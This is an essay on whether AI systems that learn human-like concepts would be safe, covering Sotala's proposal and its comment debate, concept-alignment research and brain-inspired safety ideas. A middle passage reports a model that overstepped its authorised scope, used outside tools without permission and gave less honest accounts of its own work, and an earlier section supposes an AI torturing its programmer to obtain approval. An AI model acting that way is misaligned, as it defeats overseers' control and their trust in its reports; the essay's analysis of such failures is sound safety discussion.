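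In comments on Sotala's post, Jacob Cannell suggested checking an AI's concepts by training a language module to put the AI's internal states into sentences and store them in a file for people to read. Sotala replied that the module would need retraining whenever the AI's concepts changed, and that nobody would know for sure what the new concepts meant. Cannell proposed training the module together with the rest of the system, so that the two would adapt to each other. That might keep the sentences up to date, but people would still need an independent way to tell whether they were accurate.

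### Understanding without caring

Houshalter, another commenter on Sotala's post, accepted that an AI could learn what people mean but thought the problem was that "it just doesn't care". An AI trained on a programmer's verdicts might learn that "good" is just a word the programmer says, and torture the programmer into saying it. A commenter called Kyre replied that the training data would include scenes of torture labelled as bad. With enough varied examples, the ordinary human concept should be simpler than any strange alternative that fits them all.

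Kyre's reply covers only the risk that the AI learns the wrong concept. But an AI could have the right concept of "good" and use it only to predict what people will say. Sotala recognised this, and said that his proposal was part of a strategy for grounding an AI's goals in human-like concepts before anyone gave it much freedom. So the argument also needs the premise that engineers can connect the right concepts to the AI's goals.

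Cannell thought they could do this by inferring people's goals from their behaviour and giving those goals to the AI. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, doubted that this would work even with unlimited computing power and complete knowledge of what a person would do in every situation. For example, a model could perfectly predict when a smoker who wants to quit will light another cigarette, but the prediction wouldn't show whether the smoker values the cigarette or is having a lapse. Cannell thought a powerful enough system would find a good answer, but he admitted that he didn't know how to get training data about hypothetical future situations. Those are also the situations in which orthonormal expected concepts to fail.

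A recent case shows how hard it is to tell a lack of understanding from a lack of motivation. In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to complete difficult tasks with less human help. According to Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done and less reliable at keeping to its authorised scope. It would go ahead with a task without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when this might be unsafe.

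The tests show that a model can become more capable while becoming less reliable at keeping to limits that people set. They don't show that GPT-6.1 Astra understood those limits and disregarded them, because a model with a poor concept of permission could behave the same way. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* reports more direct evidence about the earlier GPT-6 Astra. In simulated tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, without its standard safeguards, that model sometimes reasoned that an action was out of scope and took it anyway.

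Jain also described a trade-off between keeping a model within its scope and preventing "laziness", which means giving up when a task becomes difficult. Training that rewards persistence could therefore make a model more likely to exceed its scope, even if it understood the limits perfectly. If that happened here, more human-like concepts would not have solved the problem.

The case also does not show that more capable models must overstep more often. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra in October, and Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that it is more likely to stay within scope than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Terra. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released another Astra model, GPT-6.2, in November. None of this compares different learning rules, so it is not evidence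 about whether brain-like learning would help.

### Aligning concepts before values

One practical response is to work directly on shared concepts, which *Concept Alignment* (Rane, Bruna and colleagues, 2024) argues must come before any attempt to give AI systems human values. The paper gives the example of young children, who think that a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one, even after watching someone pour the same amount into each, so a child and an adult who both wanted to share juice fairly could disagree about how to do it. In a more serious example, a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian because, according to the paper, the system had no concept of someone crossing the road away from a crossing.

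They also warn against assuming that an AI means what we mean because it uses our words. Their argument comes from the philosopher W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing towards a rabbit. The word could mean "rabbit", "undetached rabbit part" or "a brief stage in the life of a rabbit". All of these fit what the linguist can see, and more pointing will not rule out every alternative.

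Rane and colleagues propose starting with a language model and connecting its words to pictures, sounds and data from a robot's sensors. Psychologists would measure what people normally share when they use a concept. For "apple", this might include how an apple looks and tastes, and that many people think first of a red one. An AI would have to share at least that much, and clear up remaining differences in conversation, as people do. Rane and colleagues point out that the usual way of training on human feedback, in which people rank a system's outputs, shapes the system's behaviour, and that nobody knows whether it encourages human-like concepts.

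Some of this is clearly feasible, since training on odd-one-out judgments has already brought vision models' representations of similarity closer to people's. But a standard based on what people have in common offers little help in situations no one has encountered. It is also doubtful that an AI must learn concepts before values. Children seem to learn what sharing is while learning that adults approve of it, and an AI might also learn concepts and values together. Even an AI that understood fairness as well as any adult could still act unfairly.

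### Copying motives instead

*AI Researcher Kaj Sotala* (Kumar, 2016) describes an earlier project in which Sotala planned to study whether deep networks could learn moral concepts, and how far learning from rewards shapes people's concepts and values. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from technology, recommended a $20,000 grant for the project.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, gives rewards a much larger role. In his series *Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety* (2022), he divides the brain into two systems. The learning system includes the cortex and acquires nearly all its knowledge during life. The steering system, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains drives that evolution built in, such as hunger, pain and the basis of social instincts. It also sends the signals that train the learning system. An AI could therefore learn exactly as the cortex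 does and still not care about people if its steering system were different.

If Byrnes is right, the part of the brain most worth copying for safety is in its objective rather than its learning rule. A more brain-like learning rule might make AI less safe by making it more capable before anyone knew how to give it decent motives. Byrnes would therefore prefer researchers to understand the steering system first. Human psychology gives his view some support, since some people understand that others are suffering but are hardly moved by it.

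Byrnes's proposal still depends on concepts. Genes can't specify in advance which neurons in the cortex will come to represent a friend in pain, because each person learns that representation. The innate drives must somehow connect to it, and Byrnes regards how they do so as a central unsolved problem. Engineers who wanted an AI to feel something like compassion would face the same problem, which would presumably be easier to solve if the AI represented other people's suffering in a recognisable way.

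*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024), by Patrick Mineault and colleagues, proposes copying more of the brain than its motives. One of its proposals is to infer the brain's objectives from recordings and behaviour, which fits well with Byrnes's programme. It also proposes copying the brain's sensory representations to make AI systems more robust, and training existing systems further on brain data.

Human motives would also be unsafe to copy unchanged. People are driven by spite and a desire for status as well as compassion, and those who gain great power often use it badly. Engineers would have to copy some drives and leave out others, but neuroscientists don't yet understand the steering system well enough to say whether compassion would work without the rest.
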